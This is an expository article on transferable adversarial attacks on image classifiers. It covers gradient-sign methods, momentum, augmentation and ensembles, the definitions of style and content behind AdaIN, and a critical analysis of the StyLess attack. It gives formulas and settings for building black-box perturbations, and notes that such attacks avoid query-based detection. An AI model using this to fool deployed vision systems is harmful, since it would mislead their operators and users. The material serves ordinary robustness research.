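# Separating style from content to make adversarial attacks transfer between neural networks

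## Adversarial examples and why some of them fool unseen models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered inconspicuously so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Typically, the attacker changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount that a viewer would take for faint noise, and an image classifier that labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. An adversarial example computed on one neural network often fools others too, even ones whose inner workings the attacker has never seen. Researchers call this transferability. It is uneven, and many examples fool only the network they were computed on, so researchers have tried many ways to improve it. Some distinguish a network's style features (texture, color, contrast) from its content features (spatial structure and the object shown), and argue that attacks transfer better when they stop exploiting style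 and target the content features that other networks share.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples and reported that they transfer between networks. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would make a network output a wrong label of their choosing, then showed the altered images to other networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, images made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in a network with two layers of 100. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in that second network. Networks trained on separate halves of the data also shared some of their mistakes. Transfer was already uneven, though, as the images made against the first network fooled a third network, of a different design, only 2.7% of the time.

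### The attacker's position

A transfer attack uses one model, the surrogate, to fool another, the target. The attacker can inspect the surrogate's weights and compute on it freely, so an attack on it is called "white-box". The attacker can't see inside the target, so an attack on it is called "black-box". Some black-box attacks send the target many trial inputs and learn from its outputs. A transfer attack sends only the finished image, so the target's operator has no run of suspicious queries to flag, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*. Transfer attacks can also work on printed images. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial images and fooled a phone's image-recognition app through its camera, without access to the app's model.

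Most attacks work within a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel. If x is the original image and x* the altered one, the condition is ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where the left side is the largest change to any pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the usual budget is 16, or 16/255 in papers that rescale pixels to the range 0 to 1. Kurakin and colleagues stayed at or below 16 because people see such a change as slight noise, if they notice it at all. But the budget is a crude measure of visibility. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks with the same budget differ greatly in how noticeable their results are.

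An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose, which is much harder. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial examples that succeed. Classifiers also make mistakes on unaltered images, so careful experimenters start from images that the models classify correctly. Otherwise, the rate includes errors that the attack did not cause.

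### From one gradient step to many

The standard attacks all build on an argument about linear models in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by w·η. If no element of η may exceed ε, the largest increase comes from moving every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so η = ε·sign(w). With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the output rises by εmn. The cap on each pixel stays the same however large the image is, but the effect grows with n, so tiny changes to the 150,528 input values of a 224 by 224 color image can add up to a large change in the output.

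A deep network is not linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues applied the argument to a linear approximation of its loss. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the network's output for image x fits the correct label y; training makes it small, and the attacker wants it large. The gradient ∇ₓJ(x, y) lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. For a small perturbation, J(x + η, y) is roughly J(x, y) + η·∇ₓJ(x, y), which has the same form as the linear model with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation under the cap is therefore ε times the sign of the gradient, and this is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

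$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The theory behind FGSM has held up less well than the method itself. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same linear region of the network. It found that they lie in different regions, and that the network is more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one.

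If the approximation holds only near the starting image, the obvious repair is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues did this in their work on printed images, and the result is iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM:

$$x^{*}_{0} = x, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x^{*}_{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^{*}_{t}, y))\}$$

Here α is the step size, and clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. A common setting is ten steps of 1.6, just enough to reach the budget of 16.

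Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, added a memory of earlier gradients. Their momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total g, which starts at zero, and follows the sign of that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x^{*}_{t}, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x^{*}_{t}, y)\|_1}, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = x^{*}_{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

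Raw gradients vary a good deal in magnitude from step to step, so the division rescales each one to make the absolute values of its elements sum to 1. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At μ = 0 the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues got the best transfer with μ near 1, the value at which all past gradients count equally.

A three-pixel example shows how FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM differ. Suppose the pixel values are 100, 150 and 200, and the first gradient is (0.03, −0.01, 0.06). FGSM uses only the gradient's signs and changes each pixel by the full 16 allowed in one step, giving 116, 134 and 216. The two iterative methods first change each pixel by 1.6, giving 101.6, 148.4 and 201.6. Suppose the gradient at this new point is (0.010, 0.001, −0.009). I-FGSM follows the signs of this gradient and reaches 103.2, 150.0 and 200.0, which returns two of the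 three pixels to their original values. MI-FGSM rescales the two gradients to (0.3, −0.1, 0.6) and (0.5, 0.05, −0.45) and adds them to get (0.8, −0.05, 0.15). This sum has the same signs as the first gradient, so the pixels keep moving in the same directions, to 103.2, 146.8 and 203.2.

A targeted attack uses the same method, except that the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

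### Overfitting to the surrogate

More steps make an attack stronger on the surrogate, but the first systematic evidence suggested that they do not help it fool other models. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained two copies of Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Of the FGSM images that fooled the first copy, 56% also fooled the second. The figure was 46% for I-FGSM and 13% for an iterative attack that aimed at the label the network considered least likely, although that attack fooled the first copy more than 99% of the time. They suggested overfitting to the first network's parameters as a possible explanation but did not pursue it. The gap between FGSM and I-FGSM nearly disappears if one includes the images that failed on the first copy,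 with error rates on the second copy of 52% and 51%.

Dong and colleagues tested this more directly. They attacked Inception v3 using between one and ten steps and tried the resulting images on three other networks. As the number of steps grew, I-FGSM's success on those networks gradually fell, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. They explain this in terms of decision boundaries, the surfaces in the space of images where a network's output switches from one label to another. Networks trained on the same task develop similar but not identical boundaries, and each has small regions of error that the others lack. In their account, an attack that greedily follows the surrogate's latest gradient easily ends in such a region, while momentum steadies the direction and carries the image past it. They measured steadier directions, but they also acknowledged a simpler possibility, which the toy example illustrates.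 When steps stop cancelling each other, the total perturbation is larger under the same per-pixel cap, and its size alone may help transfer.

A benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, shows the pattern on newer networks. They computed untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with 1,000 images, a budget of 16 and ten steps for the iterative methods. The table gives the attack success rates in percent. The last four targets are vision transformers, networks that relate patches of the image to one another through an operation called attention.

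| Target model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (the surrogate itself) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 |

Going from one step to ten doubles the success rate on ResNet-50 but lowers it on all seven other networks. The attack overfits to the surrogate, much as a model can fit its training data perfectly and do poorly on new data. Dong and colleagues compared the adversarial image to the model being trained, the surrogate to the training data, and transfer to generalization. Momentum reduces this overfitting without lowering the success rate on the surrogate, but MI-FGSM still fails on more than 70% of images against every transformer in the table. Later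 researchers have looked for many other causes, and StyLess is based on the idea that much of the remaining problem comes from the surrogate's style features.

### The standard remedies and their abbreviations

If transfer is a kind of generalization, then techniques that help models generalize should also help attacks transfer. Zhao and colleagues describe one family of attack methods as data augmentation. At each step, the attacker alters the image in a way that preserves its meaning and computes the gradient on the altered copy, so that the perturbation cannot depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. These methods usually run on top of MI-FGSM, and researchers combine both the methods and their names, as in "TI-DIM".

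*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) introduced the earliest of these methods, DI or DIM, which randomly resizes the image and pads it back to a fixed size before computing each gradient. TI, or TIM, from *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), optimizes the perturbation over shifted copies of the image. In practice, it blurs the gradient with a fixed kernel, which has nearly the same effect and takes less computation. SI, or SIM, makes several copies of the image, multiplies the pixel values of each by a different factor, and averages the gradients. Admix blends in a small portion of an image from another category. Frequency-domain attacks convert the image into its frequency components, add noise, rescale the components at random and convert the result back. Different papers abbreviate this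 method as SSA, SSM or S2IM.

Comparisons among these methods can mislead because some average over many altered copies per step and others use only one. When Zhao and colleagues gave each method the same number of copies, the older DI outperformed its successors.

An ensemble attack uses several surrogate networks at once. A perturbation that fools all of them should depend less on the quirks of any one. Dong and colleagues averaged the networks' logits, the raw class scores computed before conversion to probabilities, and attacked the average. With three surrogates, MI-FGSM fooled an unseen Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 53.6% to 69.8% when each of the three was used alone.

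### Adversarially trained models

Many of the tables in this literature include target models that their developers had already hardened against attack. Adversarial training does this by generating adversarial examples while a model trains and teaching it to label them correctly. FGSM made this practical because it needs little computation. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the loss on clean images and the loss on their FGSM versions equally, which reduced an MNIST classifier's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

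*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* applied adversarial training to ImageNet, the large photograph collection used in nearly all the later transfer experiments. Kurakin and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with one-step adversarial images. Accuracy on such images at a budget of 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell by less than one percentage point. The training gave little protection against other kinds of attack, and accuracy against the iterative least-likely-label attack was only 1.5%.

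*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) defends against transferred attacks by adding adversarial examples computed on other, already trained networks to the training data, so the model also learns from perturbations that don't come from its own gradients. The resulting versions of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2 became standard hard targets, marked in tables with suffixes such as "ens3", "ens4" and "ens". In tests by Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM images made on a single ordinary Inception v3 fooled these models between 7.8% and 15.2% of the time. When the attack used an ensemble of six networks, including the two hardened models other than the target, the range rose to between 23.3% and 40.3%. Two years later, *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* reported an average success rate of 82% against eight defenses, using TI and DI together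 with four ordinary surrogates.

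## What style and content mean inside a neural network

To target content and avoid style, an attacker must be able to compute each. The usual method comes from research on computer-generated art and uses the numbers inside a convolutional network. Such a network applies a set of small filters at every position of an image, then applies more filters to the results, layer after layer. The output of one filter across all positions is a feature map, or channel, and each value in it is an activation. One channel may have high activations wherever the image contains a diagonal edge, another wherever it contains orange. In deeper layers, a channel may respond to an eye or a wheel. Roughly, style is how strongly the channels respond over the whole image, and content is where they respond.

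### Gram matrices and the first style transfer

The definition began as a way to copy textures. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted to turn one photograph of a texture, such as pebbles, into new images that people would take for the same texture. A texture has similar statistics everywhere, so they needed a description that ignores position. They passed the photograph through VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, and computed a Gram matrix for each layer l:

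$$G^{l}_{ij} = \sum_k F^{l}_{ik} F^{l}_{jk}$$

Here F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k. The entry G_ij is large when channels i and j have high activations at the same positions. Suppose one channel has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 at four positions, and another has 2, 0, 0 and 2. The entry for the pair is 1·2 + 3·0 + 5·0 + 7·2 = 16, and the entries for each channel with itself are 84 and 8. All three numbers stay the same if the four positions are shuffled in the same way for both channels, so the matrix records which features occur together and how strongly, but not where.

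To generate a new texture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its Gram matrices matched those of the photograph. When the photograph showed an ordinary scene, the result kept the local detail but lost the overall arrangement.

A few months later, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, added a second requirement. The new image also had to match the activations of a different photograph in one of the higher layers of VGG-19, which they took to represent content. Their loss has one term for each requirement:

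$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,k}(F_{ik} - P_{ik})^2 + \beta \cdot \mathcal{L}_{style}$$

P holds the photograph's activations, and F holds those of the image being generated. The style term adds up the squared differences between Gram matrices over five layers. Given a photograph of the Tübingen riverfront and van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, the method produced an image of the riverfront in van Gogh's colors and brushwork. Changing the ratio of α to β moves the result smoothly between a recognizable photograph and a texture made from the painting.

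Gatys and colleagues called the two representations separable but conceded that content and style "cannot be completely disentangled", because usually no image exactly matches both the content of one image and the style of another. Their definitions also overlap. A layer's activations determine its Gram matrix, so their "content" at any layer includes that layer's style. The later definition, which the transfer attacks use, removes this overlap.

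### Adaptive instance normalization

Optimizing each image from noise could take minutes. Other researchers therefore trained style transfer networks, which produce the picture in a single pass and are about a thousand times faster, but each network could produce only one style. Another design covered 32 styles with a single network. The styles shared all the convolutional filters and differed only in two numbers per channel, a scale and a shift, so changing those numbers changed the style of the whole picture.

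Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, removed the limit on the number of styles by computing the scale and shift directly from a style image. Their operation, AdaIN, takes the feature maps x of a content image and y of a style image:

$$\mathrm{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\left(\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right) + \mu(y)$$

For each channel, μ is the mean of the activations over all positions and σ is their standard deviation, or spread. The fraction removes the content image's mean and spread. Multiplying by σ(y) and adding μ(y) then replaces them with the style image's.

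The earlier channel with the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 has a mean of 4. The squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, so the standard deviation is √5, or about 2.24. Suppose the same channel in the style image has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Position | Original value | After removing mean and spread | After AdaIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.34 | 8.66 |
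| 2 | 3 | −0.45 | 9.55 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.45 | 10.45 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.34 | 11.34 |

The channel's mean rose from 4 to 10, and the gap between neighboring values shrank from 2 to about 0.89. The pattern stayed the same. Position 4 still has the highest value, the four values are still evenly spaced, and removing the new mean and spread gives back the middle column exactly. The middle column is the channel's content, and the original mean and spread, (4, 2.24), were its style. A channel with the values 7, 5, 3 and 1 has the same style as the original but different content, because its values fall from position 1 to position 4 instead of rising.

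The rest of the network may respond differently even when the pattern is preserved. For example, a filter in the next layer that responds only to values above 8 responds to none of the four positions before the change and to all four afterwards. AdaIN guarantees that the content can be recovered, but a classifier may still assign a different label.

Huang and Belongie give the example of a channel that detects a certain kind of brushstroke. A painting full of such strokes gives the channel a high average, and AdaIN gives that channel the same average in the photograph while keeping the photograph's layout. Their full system uses the early and middle layers of VGG-19 as an encoder, applies AdaIN to the resulting feature maps, and passes them to a decoder, a second network that turns feature maps back into a picture. They trained the decoder on roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings.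 An attack on a classifier needs no decoder, because the classifier's later layers can take the altered feature maps directly. *StyLess* (Liang and Xiao, 2023) uses AdaIN in this way.

### Why these particular statistics

Huang and Belongie offered some evidence that the mean and spread of each channel carry style. AdaIN extends instance normalization, which removes each image's channel statistics and replaces them with learned values. Style transfer networks train faster with instance normalization than with batch normalization, which pools the statistics over many images. An earlier explanation was that instance normalization helps by removing differences in contrast, but the advantage remained when Huang and Belongie gave all the training images the same contrast. When they converted all the images to the same style, most of the advantage disappeared. The test is somewhat circular because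 they equalized the styles with a style transfer network that had learned to match Gram matrices. The result is therefore stronger evidence that two statistical definitions of style agree with each other than that either matches what people mean by the word.

The mean and spread are also only one of several ways to define style. In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) treated the activations at each position as one sample from a distribution. They proved that matching Gram matrices is equivalent to minimizing the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, when a quadratic kernel is the formula for comparing samples. Other kernels give other definitions of style. A linear kernel compares only the channel means, yet it produced pictures of comparable quality. Matching means and standard deviations also worked. The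 results differed in character, however, with the linear kernel producing thick strokes in the higher layers and the quadratic kernel finer ones.

The Gram matrix is closely related to the mean and standard deviation used by AdaIN. Dividing a channel's own Gram entry by the number of positions gives its squared mean plus its variance (the square of the standard deviation), and in the example 84/4 = 21 = 16 + 5. The rest of the Gram matrix records which channels are active together, which AdaIN does not count as style. *Neural Style Transfer* (2017), a review, also treats the Gram matrix as one option and notes that optimizing with it can be unstable. The matrix is still used to describe textures, for example in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026). Because these definitions of style differ, two researchers who each report removing an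 image's style can have removed different information.

### Objects that end up in the style

The everyday meaning of "content" includes an object's shape, but channel statistics, which AdaIN treats as style, can also contain information about shape. For example, suppose a channel responds to curved edges, and the image shows a plain ball against a plain wall. Of the channel's 100 positions, 20 lie on the ball's outline and have the value 5, and the rest are 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. If the ball were twice as wide, its outline would cover about 40 positions, which would raise the mean to about 2 and the standard deviation to about 2.45. By the AdaIN definition, the larger ball has a different style, although its color, texture and lighting are the same.

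In deep layers, the statistics can identify the object itself. Gatys and colleagues computed Gram matrices for the ImageNet photographs and trained a linear classifier to name the object from the matrices alone. With matrices from the last pooling layer of VGG-19, the correct label was among the classifier's top five guesses 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. The matrices were meant to describe texture, but they held nearly all the information about the object that the network itself used. Gatys and colleagues consider this natural, because a network that must recognize a dog anywhere in the picture can discard position. The overall activation of a channel that responds to dogs' faces can then show that a dog is present.

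That experiment used the full Gram matrix, which has over 131,000 distinct entries at that layer, while AdaIN changes only 1,024 numbers there. But in some networks the channel means alone are enough to classify the object. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions and computes its class scores from those averages. If someone applied AdaIN at that point, the network would give the photograph whatever label it gives the style image. Accuracy in the experiment by Gatys and colleagues also rose from layer to layer, so changing style in early layers is less likely to change the object. The meaning of "style" therefore depends on the layer.

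The statistics can also carry information about position. In one texture that Gatys and colleagues synthesized, a yellow box from the corner of the source photograph reappeared in the same corner, although Gram matrices store no positions. They found that some channels respond only along the borders of the image, possibly because the network pads the borders with zeros. High activation in such a channel therefore reveals location even after summing over all positions.

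For some tasks, texture or color defines the class. A ripe tomato and an unripe one can have the same outline. Pathologists classify stained tissue slides partly by color and by the texture of the cells. *Inferring low-dimensional microstructure representations using convolutional neural networks* (2016) uses Gram matrices to measure how similar two images of a material's microstructure are, because texture is the object of study. *Neural Style Representations and the Large-Scale Classification of Artistic Style* (2016) concerns paintings, where style is the label. Any network that does one of these tasks well must use features that the AdaIN definition would largely count as style. An attack that avoided style would therefore avoid using the features that the surrogate and the target are most likely to share.

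### What theory says about the split

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for arbitrary data, no algorithm can find the true division between style and content from images alone, with no one choosing the statistics. They assume that a few independent hidden factors, such as an object's position and color, generate each image. A representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one part of it. They show that for any such set of two or more factors, infinitely many other sets generate exactly the same images, with every new factor depending on every old one.

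Two factors with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution make this easy to see. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new factors:

$$\hat{z}_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \hat{z}_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new factors are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. If z₁ was position and z₂ was color, each new factor blends both. An algorithm given only the images can't determine which pair produced them, however many images it has, because both pairs produce the same images with the same frequencies. A representation that separates one pair must mix the other.

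The theorem leaves room for methods that build in assumptions. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the theorem does not account for structure in real data, which may favor one solution over the others. However, Locatello and colleagues found little sign that existing methods benefited from such structure. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, and the random starting point and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels for the true factors. AdaIN builds in an assumption of the kind the theorem requires, that style consists of channel means and spreads, but the theorem does not establish whether this assumption is a good one.

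Deliberate changes to the images are another source of information. Many vision systems learn from pairs of altered copies of a photograph, for instance two random crops with distorted colors. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) defines content as the hidden factors c that these alterations never change, and style as the factors s that they may change. The original image is x = f(c, s) and the altered one is x̃ = f(c, s̃), where f is the unknown process that generates images from factors. Style may depend on content in this setup, whereas the impossibility theorem assumes that the factors are independent.

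Von Kügelgen and colleagues then train an encoder g, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2\right] - H(g(x))$$

The first term is small when the encoder gives both versions of an image the same output, so minimizing it keeps the encoder from encoding anything that the alterations change. An encoder that gave every image the same output would also make this term zero. The second term rules that out by rewarding high entropy, H, a measure of how widely the outputs vary across images. For its outputs to vary as much as possible while ignoring style, the encoder has to use all of the content. By the theorem, the best encoder's output contains all the information in c and depends on nothing else. The theorem assumes that f is smooth and invertible, that the number of content factors is known, and that every style factor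 has some chance of changing. It also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

In simulations with five content factors and five style factors, the encoder's output predicted content almost perfectly. It predicted only 7% of the variation in style when style was independent of content and all the style factors changed, but 80% when style depended on content. An encoder can isolate content correctly and still reveal a lot about style if the two are correlated in the data, as fur is with the outline of a cat.

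An experiment by von Kügelgen and colleagues with rendered 3D objects shows how much the split between style and content depends on the alterations used in training. They trained encoders with different alterations and tested how well the output predicted known properties of a scene, with 1 as a perfect score. After training with color distortion, the score for the background's hue was 0.01, so hue had become style. After training with random crops, it was 1.00, so hue had become content, while the object's position had largely become style. Neither alteration alone preserved the object's class well, with scores of 0.42 for color distortion and 0.28 for large crops. Using both raised the score to 0.97. The low scores for each alteration alone depart from the theory, since neither changes what the object is. The researchers suggest that the encoders had used other features as shortcuts, and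 they advise caution in medical imaging, where a poor choice of alterations could remove important information.

AdaIN fits the same scheme, with the alterations applied to channels in place of images. Multiply every activation in a channel by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes aμ + b, the standard deviation becomes aσ, and removing them gives

$$\frac{(aF + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{F - \mu}{\sigma}$$

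which is the value one would have obtained without the change. So content in the AdaIN sense is whatever survives when someone rescales and shifts each channel separately, at a chosen layer of a chosen network. The split between style and content is relative to that choice. It is useful for attacks to the extent that such changes leave the object recognizable, and one has to test this for each task, since the definition can't guarantee it.

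### How much networks rely on texture

An attack gains little from changing texture unless the network uses texture to classify objects. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured how much networks use it by testing them on images with conflicting shape and texture. They started from 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories and 48 texture images, such as close-ups of animal skin, and kept only images that all four test networks classified correctly. They then combined objects and textures into 1,280 images, using the original style transfer method of Gatys and colleagues. ResNet-50 labelled one of these, a cat with the skin of an elephant, as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. Human participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of the 16 categories, with instructions that did not favor either shape or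 texture.

| Observer | Chose the shape's category (%) | Chose the texture's category (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither cue, and a substantial fraction of the images were hard for both people and networks to recognize. The four networks are convolutional designs from 2012 to 2015, so the table doesn't cover newer vision models.

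Much of this preference for texture comes from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, which made texture useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape's category over the texture's 81% of the time, up from 22% after ordinary training. It also had the correct label among its top five guesses for 82.6% of ordinary photographs, without having trained on any. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the correct label in its top five for only 16.4% of the repainted images.

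One likely reason ordinary training favors texture is that a network can label most of ImageNet from local patterns, without learning more. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most shapes, still reached 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs. A version trained and tested on the repainted photographs reached only 10.0%.

The network trained on repainted images was also more accurate than the ordinary one under every distortion in the study except blurring. These were generic distortions, such as added noise and reduced contrast, so the results don't show how the network would perform against an adversarial perturbation.

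Texture bias could either hurt or help transfer attacks. An ordinary ImageNet surrogate offers an attacker many style features to exploit, and some may be specific to that surrogate. But all four networks in the table leaned toward texture, so a perturbation that changes texture might fool all of them. Geirhos and colleagues measured how often each network followed texture, but not whether the networks rely on the same texture features. Avoiding style helps an attacker only if much of the surrogate's use of texture is not shared by other networks.

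## StyLess: attacking through a surrogate with altered style

Liang and Xiao designed StyLess on the assumption that a surrogate's style features do little to fool other networks. They compute a perturbation on many versions of the surrogate together, rather than on the surrogate alone. Each version has different channel statistics, so the attack gains little from a perturbation that works for only one set. They call the unmodified network the vanilla model and the altered versions stylized models. All versions use the same weights, and the attack requires no training.

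### How to stylize a surrogate

The attacker cuts the classifier F in two at a chosen layer. The front part, F₁, turns the image into feature maps, and the back part, F₂, turns the feature maps into class scores. A normalization layer, IN, goes in between:

$$\bar{F} = F_2 \circ \mathrm{IN} \circ F_1$$

In ResNet-50, the new layer follows the first of sixteen "bottleneck blocks" (short stacks of convolutions), so most of the network comes after it. The layer performs AdaIN, except that StyLess synthesizes each channel's new mean μ and spread σ instead of copying them from a style image:

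$$\mu = \beta(\lambda\mu_x + (1-\lambda)\mu_s), \qquad \sigma = \gamma(\lambda\sigma_x + (1-\lambda)\sigma_s)$$

The subscript x marks the statistics of the image under attack, and s marks those of a style image, which can be any image at all. The number λ mixes the two, and β and γ scale the mixture, with a separate value for every channel. For each stylized model, Liang and Xiao pick λ at random between 0 and 0.2, and β and γ between 0 and 2. The style image therefore supplies at least 80% of the mixture, and the scaling can shrink a channel's spread to almost nothing or double it. (They call σ the variance, but the formula uses it as a standard deviation.)

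The channel from the earlier AdaIN example has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.24. In the style image, the same channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.1, the mixed mean is 0.1·4 + 0.9·10 = 9.4, and the mixed standard deviation is 0.1·2.24 + 0.9·1 = 1.12. The table shows how two possible draws of β and γ change the channel.

| Draw | β | γ | New mean | New standard deviation | New values |
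|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.70 | 1.69 | 2.44, 3.95, 5.45, 6.96 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.5 | 11.28 | 0.56 | 10.53, 11.03, 11.53, 12.03 |

Both draws keep the pattern of four evenly spaced, rising values. Draw A happens to be close to the original channel, while draw B nearly triples the mean and cuts the spread to a quarter of the original.

"Style" in StyLess means a random setting of the channel statistics. Each channel gets its own independently drawn β and γ, so the result is generally not the style of any real picture. In a photograph, channels that respond to similar things tend to be strong or weak together, and independent draws don't preserve this pattern.

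Some values of β, γ and λ ruin the classifier, so before using a stylized model, Liang and Xiao check that it gives the unaltered image either the vanilla model's label or the correct one. If it doesn't, they draw new values. They write that stylized models can manipulate style "without compromising model accuracy". The check guarantees this for the image under attack, but a stylized model that passes may still fail on many other images. Passing the check also doesn't show whether the new statistics changed only texture and lighting or also some information about shape.

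### Eleven gradients per step

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on the vanilla model, then synthesizes ten new stylized models and computes a gradient on each. The attacker adds the eleven gradients, puts the sum through the momentum rule of MI-FGSM, and moves every pixel according to the sign of the result. A full attack takes 50 steps and so uses 500 stylized models, each with freshly drawn statistics. In symbols, the aim is

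$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x_s}\,\mathcal{L}(\bar{F}_{x_s}(x+\delta), y) + \mathcal{L}(F(x+\delta), y)$$

where δ is the perturbation, ℒ is the loss and 𝔼 is an average over style images. This formula gives the vanilla model as much weight as all the stylized models together. The published algorithm does something different. As Liang and Xiao set it out, it adds the ten stylized gradients without averaging them. If all the gradients are of similar size, the vanilla model supplies about one eleventh of the total instead of half.

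Liang and Xiao also use an unusually large step size of 8, which is half the budget, while the common setting is 1.6. Two steps in the same direction use up the budget, and a pixel that never reaches pure black or pure white can only be 0, 8 or 16 away from its original value.

### The argument from the loss gap

Liang and Xiao support this design with a measurement. They attacked ResNet-50 with I-FGSM and MI-FGSM and tracked the loss of the vanilla model and of stylized models as the attack went on. The vanilla model's loss rose much faster, so the difference between them widened. They call the average difference the stylized loss gap:

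$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_s}\left[\mathcal{L}(F(x), y) - \mathcal{L}(\bar{F}_{x_s}(x), y)\right]$$

To interpret the gap, they suppose that each loss is the sum of a content part and a style part:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{c} + \mathcal{L}^{s}_{x}, \qquad \bar{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L}^{c} + \mathcal{L}^{s}_{x_s}$$

The content part of the loss is the same in both models, and Liang and Xiao suppose that unseen networks share it too. Each style part belongs to one model only. Subtracting the stylized model's loss from the vanilla model's cancels the content part, so the gap between them is the vanilla style loss minus the stylized one. On this reading, a widening gap means that the attack increasingly raises a loss that no other network shares. Attacking the stylized models as well adds their style losses to the sum, and Liang and Xiao expect this to limit how much the attack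 raises the vanilla model's style loss.

This works only if the loss splits as described, the style part is specific to the surrogate, and the gap comes from style.

Liang and Xiao introduce the split with the word "hypothetically", and their own normalization layer gives a reason to doubt it. Let c be a channel's content, meaning its values after the mean and spread are removed. The back part of the network receives σc + μ, so the spread σ multiplies any change the attacker makes to c. If the content loss were identical in both models, it could not depend on σ in this way.

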